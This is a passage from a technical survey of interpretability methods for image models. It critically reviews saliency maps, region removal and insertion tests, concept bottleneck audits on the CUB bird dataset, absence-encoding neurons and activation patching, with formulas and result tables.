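For larger changes they recommend running the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of input, and the question is whether changing one pixel by up to $\delta$ can move the output by $\varepsilon$. Running the model on $n$ random values of the pixel never gives a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

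$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

If the fraction in brackets is 0.1, then 22 runs give a 90 percent chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of pixels. Their example with a ten-pixel watermark needs roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90 percent. A region test needs far fewer because it tests only one replacement for the whole region.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof, written in Lean, of a different limit. When inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable, and complete in the sense of ordering every pair. The argument relies on equally good models ranking the same inputs differently. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, which is a reason not to expect one saliency ranking to hold for every network trained on the same photographs. A region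 test on one fixed network avoids this conflict because its result applies only to that network.

### What saliency maps are good for

Saliency maps remain useful because they take little compute. A gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass, however many patches the image has. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that methods that alter the input measure effects directly but could take hours for a single image. Faster hardware and coarser patches have reduced that time, but the total is still long for someone studying thousands of latents. Testing each of 196 patches takes 196 runs per image, and testing every pair takes another 19,110.

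Gradients and AttnLRP also don't need a fill, so a grey box or a patch of noise can't distort their maps. When a region test and a gradient map disagree, the fill may be the cause, so a researcher should try other fills before rejecting the map.

A saliency map is best used to choose which regions to test. If it narrows 196 patches to ten, testing each of the ten and every pair of them takes only 55 removal runs. For the "Despair" latent, CaFE's map identifies the pills as a candidate region.

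This approach can still miss regions that the map scores too low. A gradient map may be dark over the only evidence for a saturated feature, or over both of two interchangeable objects. Including a few large, low-scoring regions helps catch these cases. If removing everything outside the map's bright areas switches the feature off, either those areas leave out something the feature depends on or the fill is interfering.

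## How do region tests disagree with concept attributions?

A concept attribution gives a feature a name, such as "beak" or "striped". People usually choose the name because the feature is active on images, or parts of images, that carry the matching label. That is only a correlation, so a region test can contradict the name. If a "beak" feature stays active after someone removes the beak from every image, something else in those images is enough to activate it.

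### How a feature gets its name

The simplest way to label a feature is to collect the images that activate it most and name what they have in common. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) automates this for SAE latents in CLIP by giving GPT-4o the top images for each latent, with masks showing where it fires, and asking for a short description.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compare the place where a unit fires with outlines that people have drawn. Their image collection has labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For unit $k$ and concept $c$ they compute the intersection over union,

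$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|},$$

where $M_k$ is the area in which the unit's activation is in its top 0.5 percent, $L_c$ is the area labelled as the concept, and the sums run over images. The unit takes the name of its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

Two areas of equal size reach the 0.04 threshold when they share about 8 percent of their pixels. The threshold is low partly because $M_k$ can cover only 0.5 percent of all positions. If sky fills 10 percent of the pixels, a unit that fires only on sky can't score much above 0.05. Names must also come from the list of concepts, so one unit that a person had described as responding to horizontal lines was labeled "crosswalk".

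Choi and Lim run a similar comparison on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with outlined regions, matching SAE latents to 150 categories. The latents' average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.399, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.302 and 0.098 for attention maps from two vision-language models. Overlap with an outline is better evidence than a shared image label because it also checks position. But it assumes that a feature fires at the location of its cause, so a latent that fires over the floor because of a dog would be named "floor".

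To build a linear probe, a researcher starts with a label and trains a linear classifier to predict it from the model's internal vectors. TCAV, which Been Kim and others introduced in 2018, trains such a probe to separate images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images, and treats the probe's weight vector as the concept's direction. It then computes, for example, the share of zebra images in which moving the internal vector slightly along this direction raises the "zebra" score. A high share means that the class score is sensitive to the direction, but it doesn't show that stripes in the picture cause the model's vector to move along it.

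For a concept bottleneck model, researchers first choose a concept such as "black tail", then train a score to predict which images have that label. The label usually applies to the whole image and doesn't mark where the tail is, so training rewards any evidence that predicts the label.

### Two things that share a name

Choi and Lim estimate that about 75 percent of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtle pictures show a beach. Suppose a collection has 100 leatherback pictures, 75 with a beach, and 900 other pictures, 18 with a beach. A latent that responds only to sand would fire on the 93 beach pictures, and 81 percent of those contain a turtle. Someone who looked at the images that activate it most strongly could easily name it "sea turtle".

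If turtles and sand always appeared together, no image-level statistic could separate a turtle detector from a sand detector. Altering the pictures can:

| Picture | Turtle detector | Sand detector | Detector that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle on sand | on | on | on |
| Turtle removed | off | on | off |
| Sand removed | on | off | off |
| Both removed | off | off | off |

Removing only the turtle would still not distinguish the turtle detector from the detector that needs both things, so the researcher has to remove each one in turn.

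ConceptScope also includes masking tests, which black out the area where a latent fires or keep only that area. These tests measure CLIP's score for the image's class, not the latent's activation.

Labels can also make it unnecessary for a model to look at a concept at all. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give the example of a fruit collection that contains cherries but no strawberries, in which "red fruit" and "circular fruit" always have the same label. They also give a bound for less extreme cases. Suppose $s$ cues from other concepts each predict the value of the missing concept with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, and each cue occurs with a probability of at least $\beta$. Then some predictor that uses only the other concepts has an error of at most

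$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.3$ and ten cues, the limit is about 8 percent. The second term, the chance that none of the cues occurs, is correct only if the cues occur independently, a condition the theorem doesn't state. The markings of one bird species tend to appear together, so ten markings may cover few more images than one.

### Early part-removal tests

Most tests of concept scores use CUB, the collection of bird photographs mentioned above. It has 11,788 pictures of 200 species, labelled with features such as wing colour and with the positions of 15 body parts, so a researcher can cover the part a concept refers to without searching for it.

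*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) shows an example in which an ordinary concept bottleneck model gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4 percent for an image of a bird. After the researchers removed the bird's whole head from the image, the probability was still 82.7 percent. The Grad-CAM map for the concept had highlighted the bird's underparts.

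To test more than one picture, they set the pixels of the relevant part to zero for ten groups of concepts and measured how often the concept predictions were right. Accuracy fell much further in a model they had trained to predict each concept from matching regions than in a simpler version of the same model. They suspect that ordinary models go wrong because these models average the features of all image regions before predicting any concept.

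Raman and colleagues blacked out the part that a concept names and added a control in which they blacked out parts that belong to unrelated concepts. On CUB, the mask covered pixels within a radius of 30 percent of the image's width around the part's centre, except those closer to another part. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they masked labelled objects. The table gives the average absolute change in the concept's predicted probability.

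| Model | CUB: named part | CUB: unrelated part | COCO: named object | COCO: unrelated object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 | not tested | not tested |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

A label-free bottleneck gets its concepts from a language model and doesn't need people to label them in each image. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with a vector as well as a score, and its class predictor takes the vectors as input. The probabilistic version also models the uncertainty in each vector.

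The values in the table are low partly because the average includes concepts that are absent from the picture. CUB's 112 standard concepts form 28 groups. If one concept in each group is present, a model that stops predicting every present concept when its part is masked, and never changes its prediction for an absent one, scores only 0.25. Masking the named part had almost the same effect as masking an unrelated part, which is stronger evidence than the low values. Mean-colour masks gave similar results. Raman and colleagues also tested tail colour and tail shape, using only predictions with at least 75 percent confidence, and even large masks didn't change them much.

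They also tested artificial pictures in which the shape at one position gave no information about the shape at another. Masking a shape changed the ordinary model's scores for that shape by 0.500 on average, which is the ideal value when one of two concepts is present. Masking other shapes changed them by only 0.052. Yet an optimiser that could set the pixels outside the shape to any values could change the scores completely. A feature can therefore pass a masking test and still be affected by pixels elsewhere in the image.

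In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) zeroed all pixels in a box around the part that a concept names. On CUB, two label-free models kept 87 and 90 percent of the concept's score. Their own model, which uses CLIP to tie each concept to matching patches, kept 79 percent.

These percentages make the models look less responsive than they are, because Jeon and colleagues passed each raw score through a sigmoid, which turns zero into 0.5. For the model that kept 87 percent, the reported averages imply a starting value of about 0.86, so it would have kept 58 percent even if the raw score had fallen to zero. The study also reports no control masks, so we can't tell how much of each drop came from having a black box in the picture.

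### The CUB audit

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) traces how concept scores come to depend on the wrong part. One crowd worker described each photograph, but most studies replace these descriptions with a majority vote for the species, so every picture of a species gets the same 112 labels. The two sets of labels agree on only about 82 percent of image and concept pairs. A model that recognises the species can infer every species-level label correctly, including those for the tail when the tail is out of view.

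Classifiers given only the per-image concept labels identified the right species 37.5 percent of the time at best, while common concept bottleneck models exceed 70 percent. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5 percent as a rough reference, not a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and record only whether a concept is present. They looked for the source of the extra accuracy in information that bypasses the concept scores and in information about the species within the scores.

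Trained on species-level labels, the CEM named the right species 76.9 percent of the time. A linear probe on its concept scores alone reached 69.7 percent, and one on its internal vectors reached 75.0 percent. With per-image labels, the gap between the probes was larger. The model reached 67.5 percent, the probe on the scores 52.2 percent and the probe on the vectors 68.6 percent. The vectors therefore contain species information that someone inspecting the scores can't see.

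To study the scores themselves, Saralajew and colleagues built a model in which each feature can depend only on a patch 33 pixels wide. For each concept, the model computes a vector at every position, compares it with a learned vector for that concept, and takes the highest similarity as the score. They trained it only to predict concepts. A probe could identify the species from its scores 43 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a similar model built on ResNet50, whose features can depend on most or all of the image. The probe's accuracy was 32 percent with patches 17 pixels wide and 16 percent with patches 9 pixels wide.

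Smaller patches also lowered concept accuracy, from 95.8 percent with ResNet50 to 90.4, 84.0 and 76.2 percent as the patches shrank, because a tiny patch can't contain a whole wing pattern or the shape of a part. Training the 33-pixel model to predict both concepts and species raised the probe's accuracy from 43 to 55 percent but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 percent.

### Reading the tail from the head

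The local model's score comes from a single patch, so the patch's location is known exactly without a saliency method. Saralajew and colleagues checked how often the patch was within about 34 pixels of the named part in images 224 pixels wide. They used only cases in which the part was visible, the annotator was fairly certain the concept was present, and the model predicted the concept.

| Part named by the concept | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
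|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model often predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head. The head is a good indicator of the species, which determines every label, so it also predicts tail colour. Using per-image labels with the same architecture weakened this shortcut, but didn't fix the problem for tails and legs, which are small and often hard to see.

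The audit then blurred the part each concept refers to and compared the result with those from random masks and masks on unrelated parts. Both models in this test were trained on species-level labels.

| Measurement | Local-patch model | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the concept score | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Image and concept pairs | 69,228 | 25,994 |
| Drop when the named part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
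| Drop beyond that of a random mask | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Drop beyond that of an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Predicted class changed | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The local model's scores are similarities between −1 and 1, while the CEM's are probabilities between 0 and 1. The models also use different networks, image crops and test pairs. For these reasons, the results don't show that the local model is 13 times as responsive as the CEM, and Saralajew and colleagues compare masks only within each model.

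The small drop of 0.034 in probability could also understate the change in the raw score before the sigmoid. If the CEM's raw score for a concept fell from 8 to 4, for example, its probability would fall only from 0.9997 to 0.982. Measuring the drop in the raw score instead, and dividing it by that score's usual spread across images, would make the test more informative and the models easier to compare.

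Subtracting the contrasts from the drop implies that, within the CEM, a random mask lowered the score by 0.017 and masking an unrelated part lowered it by 0.031, almost as much as masking the named part. The CEM's score for "black tail" therefore falls only slightly more when the tail is masked than when some other part of the bird is masked.

Blurring the named part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4 percent of pairs, even though the scores hardly changed. This is possible because the class predictor takes the vectors as input. The audit doesn't report how often random masks changed the species, so some of these changes may come from blurring in general. The audit describes the local model's 29.1 percent as a change in the model's own class prediction, but this figure is harder to interpret because training never updated the model's class layer, which performs at chance.

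For the local model, scores dropped by 0.437 on average, but the drop varied widely between parts. Blurring the head lowered the scores of the concepts mapped to it by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135. This can happen because, in this model, blurring a wing can't affect a patch that doesn't overlap the wing. If the highest similarity for "yellow wing" comes from the head, blurring the wing can't lower the score.

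These two figures show that wing and tail concepts depend only weakly on wings and tails. They don't measure how a wing concept responds when the head is blurred, which would be the most direct test of the shortcut. The unrelated masks, which for a wing concept include the head, provide indirect evidence. They lowered the local model's scores by about 0.284 on average, compared with 0.082 for random masks.

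The shortcut also affects people who try to correct the model. Someone who sees a black tail and raises the "black tail" score changes a number that the class predictor may have learned to use as evidence from the head. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test such corrections, so we don't know how much harm this does.

### CLIP scores when the part is missing

Many recent concept bottleneck models use CLIP's similarity between an image and a phrase as the concept score instead of training on labels. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these scores depend on the named part being visible. It compared pictures of a class with the part visible, pictures of the same class with the part not visible, and pictures of another class that never has the part.

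| Collection | Same class, part visible | Same class, part missing | Other class | Missing scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (buildings) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the pictures without the part had the higher average, so guessing would give 50 percent. CLIP's scores differed clearly between classes but barely changed with the presence of the part.

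This compares different photographs, so it is not a removal test. Pictures missing a part are more often close-ups, and Kazmierczak and colleagues note that this may raise their scores. A removal test would keep the framing the same by covering the part in a picture where it is visible, with a control mask elsewhere.

They also tried to remove the influence of context. CLIP's score is approximately a sum of contributions from its attention heads at each patch, so they gave more weight to heads whose contributions overlapped with outlines of the concept. Detection of visible parts improved only slightly, from between 0.485 and 0.550 to between 0.533 and 0.596, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Concept bottleneck models built on the new scores lost little classification accuracy (at most 0.75 points), but the scores may still contain most of the context.

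### Decodable information and used information

A probe can find information in a model's internal vectors that the model doesn't use, and it can miss information that the model does use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both errors in a vision transformer that counts objects. They trained it on artificial pictures of one to ten black shapes, each filling one or three whole patches, until it counted perfectly.

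Huang and Chang measured use by activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. One picture contained objects A and B, and a second contained only A. They copied A's token from the two-object run into the one-object run. At the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. Since A was the same in both pictures, its token must have carried something about the other object. But a linear probe trained on object tokens at those layers couldn't recover the count accurately.

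At the final layers, the probe recovered the count from object tokens more than 90 percent of the time, but copying those tokens no longer changed the answer. A probe could also read the count from the class token by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only near the end of the network.

| Token and depth | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying the token change the answer? |
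|---|---|---|
| Object token, middle layers | poorly | yes |
| Object token, final layers | yes | no |
| Class token, middle layers | yes | no |
| Class token, final layers | yes | yes |

The network's structure explains part of this. The classifier reads only the class token, so object tokens can no longer affect the answer after the last attention layer has run. When the researchers copy something into the class token at a middle layer, later attention steps continue to write to that token and can overwrite what was copied.

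The results are consistent across 20 pairs of pictures, but they come from one model and a very simple task. Copying also didn't transfer an exact count. When only one of three objects was left in a picture, copying in that object's token from the full picture raised the answer from 1 to 2, never to 3.

A successful probe doesn't show which part of the picture supplies the information or whether the model uses it. A region test on the probe's output can answer the first question. Answering the second requires changing the internal vector and measuring the model's output, as the zeroing experiments on aircraft latents did.

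### When context is good evidence

A concept score that doesn't depend on the part it names isn't necessarily a mistake. Raman and colleagues point out that the tail is hidden in some CUB photographs, but a model can still predict its colour from the chest. People also infer hidden features. Saralajew and colleagues show a picture in which only the bird's head is visible, yet the annotator recorded concepts for the body and tail.

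Correlation between body parts also complicates the removal test. If a certain kind of head almost always appears with a black tail, a good predictor's "black tail" score should stay high after the tail is blurred. The model might still use the tail when it is visible, and rely on the head only when it isn't. Recolouring a visible black tail white would distinguish this from a model that ignores tails, because the score should fall if the model uses the tail at all. Training on species-level labels does little to teach a model to use the tail, because every picture of a species has the same label whatever the tail looks like.

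Raman and colleagues accept that context can make predictions accurate, but they don't consider it a benefit. They argue that a "black tail" score based on other parts no longer explains what the model detected in the image, and that the score will fail when the usual combination of parts changes. An estimate of the tail's probable colour can use any evidence, so their objection matters mainly when people use the score to report that the tail is visibly black, which requires evidence from the tail itself.

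Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defends a related practice. Leakage means that a concept's representation contains information beyond the concept itself, for example about the class. In symbols, a concept $C_i$ with representation $\hat C_i$ leaks information about the class $Y$ if

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Espinosa Zarlenga, who is also an author of the locality study, argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A list without "scales" may not be enough to identify a reptile, so a model that uses only the listed concepts loses accuracy. The extra information is benign, on this view, if the model stays accurate and its predictions still improve when people correct its concepts.

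This is a good reason to let a model carry extra information, and Saralajew and colleagues accept it. It supports the CEM's use of vectors more than it supports a "black tail" score that doesn't respond to the tail. A model could keep the missing information in a separate channel and still compute each concept's score from the part that the concept names.

Noisy labels can also make a sound feature fail a region test. If an image is labelled as showing a white tail but the tail is out of view, blurring its supposed position can't remove it. A mask centred on a single marked point may leave the end of a long tail uncovered. A feature named from poor labels may also be tested on the wrong part.

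Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain the CEM's average drop of 0.034, based on a rough estimate from the audit's figures. The species-level and per-image labels disagree on about 18 percent of pairs. In roughly a third of those, or 6 percent of all pairs, the species-level label is positive for a concept that the annotator didn't record. If a quarter of all labels are positive, about a quarter of the positive ones are doubtful. A sound feature that drops by 0.5 when its part is visible would then have an average drop of about 0.375. To reduce that average to 0.034, 93 percent of the positive labels would have to be wrong.

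Getting better part labels doesn't require annotating every picture. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) describes a model that assigns each CUB concept to a fixed body part and learns where the parts are. With part positions for well under one percent of the training pictures, the model achieved about three-quarters of the pointing accuracy it had with positions for all of them. But the EA-CBM results showed that a score can be attributed to the right part without depending much on it, so the tail scores would still need a removal test.

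## What evidence does a box miss?

A box can only mark something that is in the picture, so it can't show when a feature fires because something is absent. Even a correct box shows only where evidence enters the network, not which tokens carry it by the time the feature fires.

### Neurons that fire because something is missing

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define an encoded absence as follows. Take an image $x$ and a concept, such as the snout of a particular dog breed. Let $C$ be 1 if the concept is visible and 0 if it isn't. A neuron with activation $z$ encodes the absence of the concept in that image if

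$$z([x, C=1]) < z([x, C=0]).$$

In one example, Hesse and colleagues built a tiny convolutional network based on a model of how flies detect motion. One group of cells responds to rightward movement and another to leftward movement, and an output cell subtracts the leftward signal from the rightward one. The output cell responds strongly only when something moves right and nothing moves left. The Integrated Gradients map for a rightward sequence highlighted the rightward motion, but it couldn't show that the absence of leftward motion mattered too.

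Such a neuron needs a negative connection from whatever detects the unwanted concept, and it needs something else to activate it, which can be another concept, an average over the layer below, or a constant offset. The source of activation determines what a region test will find.

Suppose $c$ is 1 when a Border collie's face is visible and $r$ is 1 when a Leonberger's face is visible. One invented neuron computes $3c - 4r$ and another computes $2 - 4r$, and a ReLU sets negative values to zero. The table shows their activations for a photograph of a collie alone.

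| Picture | $3c - 4r$ | $2 - 4r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 2 |
| Collie's face removed | 0 | 2 |
| Only the collie's face kept | 3 | 2 |
| Only fill | 0 | 2 |
| Leonberger's face added beside the collie | 0 | 0 |

For the neuron on the left, both region tests identify the collie's face, which is correct but incomplete, as with the suppressed feature in the earlier toy table. For the neuron on the right, no region is necessary, because what affects the neuron isn't in the picture. The usual check on the fill would reject this neuron before any test began, since the neuron stays on when the fill covers the whole image. A researcher should try adding things to the picture before discarding such a feature.

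### Searching for what suppresses a neuron

Hesse and colleagues adapt two standard tools to find candidates. Researchers normally compute an attribution map for "Border collie" on pictures of Border collies, which seldom contain a Leonberger. So Hesse and colleagues compute the attribution for the same output on pictures of other classes and look for regions with negative scores. They call this non-target attribution.

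They also reverse feature visualisation, which normally looks for the input that activates a neuron most, by looking for the input that minimises the neuron's value before the ReLU. They use the value before the ReLU because the ReLU turns every suppressed value into zero. For networks trained on ImageNet, they slid a window 48 pixels wide across the validation photographs and kept the eight patches that gave each channel its lowest values.

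In several ResNet-50 channels that matter for one class, the patches with the lowest values showed parts of similar classes. For instance, a channel that responds to Border collies had its lowest values on patches of Leonbergers. The researchers hand-picked three of the eight patches for each illustration, and the full sets were more mixed.

### The insertion test

A low value on a patch by itself doesn't show that the patch would suppress the neuron in another picture. To test for suppression, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated each channel most and pasted a patch into a random corner of each. They used random patches as a control, since any pasted square covers part of the image and adds a seam. The table gives average activations in the last layer before the classifier.

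| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches lowered the average by 65 percent in VGG19 and by about 80 percent in ResNet-50, compared with random patches. The effect in ResNet-50 was also large near the input but smaller in the middle layers.

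Hesse and colleagues also tested labels from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, some of which include the word "NOT". Pasting in the concept after "NOT" lowered VGG19's activations no further than a random patch did (2.51 against 2.53). These "NOT" labels record where a neuron's active area doesn't overlap a concept, and a neuron can be inactive on a concept that doesn't suppress it.

The choice of where to read the activation makes the main results harder to interpret. For the two convolutional networks, the figures are averages over all positions, so they include the low values of the pasted patch itself, which was chosen for its low activation. On ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid, the average would fall by 0.13 if three positions under the patch fell by about 2.1 each, even if the original peak stayed the same. For the vision transformer, Hesse and colleagues used the lowest value at any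 token, which could be a token under the pasted patch. Reading the token where the feature originally peaked would show whether the patch suppresses the feature there.

They found a statistically significant effect in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. These counts include every channel or neuron with a reliable drop, however small, and the researchers had selected each patch for its low activation. Even a weak negative connection can be enough to meet their definition. The counts therefore don't show that most of these neurons respond mainly to absence.

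For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the researchers found the most important channel and pasted the eight patches that activated it least around the border. The prediction changed in 84 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for random patches. But the pasted patches can also add evidence for another class, as when a patch shows a different dog. When the researchers allowed activations to fall but not rise, the prediction changed in 8.2 percent of cases, compared with 3.5 percent for random patches. Suppression therefore changed some predictions, but most of the original effect probably came from the added evidence.

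An insertion test on an internal feature can use the same composites as a removal test, with the suspected suppressor $s$ as the fill. Let $R$ be the place where the researcher pastes the patch, and let $q^{(1)}, \dots, q^{(K)}$ be random patches of the same size. The suppression beyond that of a random patch is

$$S(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z\big(q^{(k)}_R\,x_{\bar R}\big) - z\big(s_R\,x_{\bar R}\big).$$

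The feature should be on in $x$. The region $R$ should normally avoid the reading point and any region that a removal test has shown to be necessary. The researcher can also run the test in reverse, by covering the suppressor in a picture that contains it and checking whether the feature turns on.

This overlap between the two tests creates a problem for ordinary removal tests. Hesse and colleagues point out that removing a concept from a picture means filling the gap with other content, which may introduce new concepts. If a researcher covers the sky above a collie with part of another photograph that happens to show a Leonberger, the collie neuron may switch off, which would make the sky look necessary even though it held no evidence.

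An insertion test could also help interpret the "Elsewhere" latents that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2. Masking the rabbit did not show whether the latent represents "rabbit, but not here". If it does, pasting rabbit fur over a background patch where the latent fires should switch it off at that patch. In this test, the fur has to cover the reading point, so the control should be a different texture pasted in the same place.

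### A diagnosis based on a missing sticker

A network can also make a wrong prediction because something is absent from the image. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on photographs of skin lesions after adding a coloured patch to every benign case and no malignant case, which exaggerates a pattern in a real medical collection. A network can learn that the patch means "benign" and also that a missing patch means "malignant". A photograph of a malignant lesion has no patch to remove, so a removal test can't reveal the second shortcut.

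One remedy penalises the network during training when the patch contributes to the "benign" score. With this penalty, the network correctly classified 88 percent of malignant images without a patch, but only 17 percent of those with one. Its "malignant" score apparently still depended on the patch being absent. Hesse and colleagues then also penalised the patch's negative contribution to the "malignant" score, which raised accuracy on malignant images with a patch to 43 percent.

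They conclude that their method removes the bias, because accuracy on images without patches rose to 81 percent, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data. But a network that ignored the patches would be equally accurate on malignant images with and without them, so the gap between 88 and 43 percent shows that much of the dependence remained.

### Following a cue through the layers

Pixel tests also don't show what happens to evidence after it enters the network. Wang and Lu study this by running a classifier on two matched images, one with a visual cue and one without it. At a chosen layer, they replace the internal states at the cue's location in the run with the cue with those from the cue-free run, then let the remaining layers run as usual. They repeat this separately at each layer, starting each time from the unaltered runs.

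Let $h_l^+(u)$ be the state at position $u$ and layer $l$ in the original run, and $h_l^-(u)$ the state in the cue-free run. Let $M_l(u)$ be 1 if the position lies over the cue and 0 otherwise. Locality is the share of the total difference between the runs that lies at the cue's location:

$$L_l = \frac{\sum_u M_l(u)\,\lVert h_l^+(u) - h_l^-(u)\rVert}{\sum_u \lVert h_l^+(u) - h_l^-(u)\rVert}.$$

Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect that the replacement removes:

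$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l^{\text{swap}}}{z(x) - z(x^-)}.$$

Here $x^-$ is the cue-free image, and $z_l^{\text{swap}}$ is the output after the replacement at layer $l$. Wang and Lu use the score of the originally predicted class for $z$, but the formula works equally well for an internal feature. A value of 1 means replacing the states at the cue's location has the same effect as removing the cue from the picture, and a value of 0 means the replacement has no effect.

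Locality and withdrawability can differ widely, as they do for the invented latent that fires over the floor because of a dog. Before the layer that copies the dog information to the floor's token, only the dog's token differs between the runs, so locality is 1. Replacing that token switches the latent off, so withdrawability is also 1. After the copying layer, the dog's token differs by 10 (the length of the vector with components 6 and 8) and the floor's token by 1.5, so locality is still 10/11.5, or 0.87. But withdrawability is 0, because the floor's token already contains the dog information and replacing the dog's token no longer affects the latent.

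In Wang and Lu's experiments on classifiers, locality usually failed first. They used four image datasets. Waterbirds places cut-out birds on land or water backgrounds, and UrbanCars combines cars with a background and an additional object. Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs in six environments, and ImageNet-9 recombines objects and backgrounds from ImageNet. The cue was always the entire background, except when it was the additional object in UrbanCars. Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the class score by at least 0.5.

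"Lock-in" here means a lasting loss of withdrawability. It begins at the first of three consecutive layers where $W_l$ is 0.2 or less. In the table, depth runs from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at its last block.

| Images | ResNet-50: locality fell first | ResNet-50: median lock-in depth | ViT-B/16: locality fell first | ViT-B/16: median lock-in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.7% | 0.61 | 88.5% | 0.57 |
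| UrbanCars | 79.6% | 0.66 | 82.9% | 0.62 |
| Spawrious | 78.4% | 0.64 | 81.6% | 0.60 |
| ImageNet-9 | 76.9% | 0.67 | 80.3% | 0.63 |

Between 84 and 93 percent of pairs reached lock-in, depending on the images and the network. The lock-in depth was fairly stable when Wang and Lu built the cue-free image in different ways. Across 2,312 pairs, the depths from two kinds of replacement background had a rank correlation of 0.79 and a median difference of 0.11. Replacing a wider area around the cue delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it.

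The order of the two declines is less certain, because the thresholds make locality more likely to appear to fall first. Locality counts as fallen once it drops to half its initial value, but withdrawability has to drop to 0.2. If both fell in a straight line from 1 to 0, locality would cross its threshold at depth 0.5 and withdrawability at 0.8, even though the curves were identical. Wang and Lu tried withdrawability thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, but both are still stricter than the one for locality. Using the same threshold for both would be a fairer test.

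Locality also depends on the size of the cue. If a background covers 80 percent of the positions, a difference spread evenly over the image gives a locality of 0.8. A value of 0.5 would mean that the average position on the bird differs four times as much as the average background position, so the difference has become concentrated on the bird rather than spread out.

In vision transformers, lock-in may largely reflect the class token, which Wang and Lu never replace. If the classifier takes only the class token as input, withdrawability must reach zero by the end, just as object tokens stopped affecting the answer in Huang and Chang's counting model. Lock-in before the last block could mean that the class token already contains the cue, even if little of it has reached other image tokens. A separate run that also replaces the class token would show whether the cue is mainly there or in other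 image tokens.

None of this undermines a removal test on pixels, because the network starts again from the altered picture and no trace of the removed cue can persist in later layers. Lock-in matters when researchers edit tokens partway through the network and assume that each token still represents its own patch.

### Patching activations into a blank image

Wang and Lu's replacement is a removal test inside the network. The corresponding keep test copies a region's internal states from the original run into a run on a blank image. The CAAP method in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) uses this keep test to score image patches.

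For each patch, CAAP copies the states of a 3 by 3 block of tokens around it into the run on the blank image. It does this at every layer in the first two-thirds of the network, then lets the remaining layers run. The patch is assigned the resulting score for the class of interest.

Izadi and colleagues developed CAAP because both pixel tests can underestimate a patch's importance. Removing one patch may do nothing if other patches hold the same evidence. Keeping one patch in a blank image removes its surroundings, so a dog's ear may not activate the features it would activate next to the rest of the head. CAAP copies states that were computed from the full image and so already include some of that context.

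They compared CAAP with pixel versions of the two tests, using the same 3 by 3 blocks. The table gives the area under each ranking's insertion curve minus the area under its deletion curve, so higher is better.

| Model | CAAP | Pixels kept in a blank image | Pixels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 13.9 | 10.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.5 | 12.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 37.0 | 29.6 | 20.4 |
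| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 31.2 | 18.8 |

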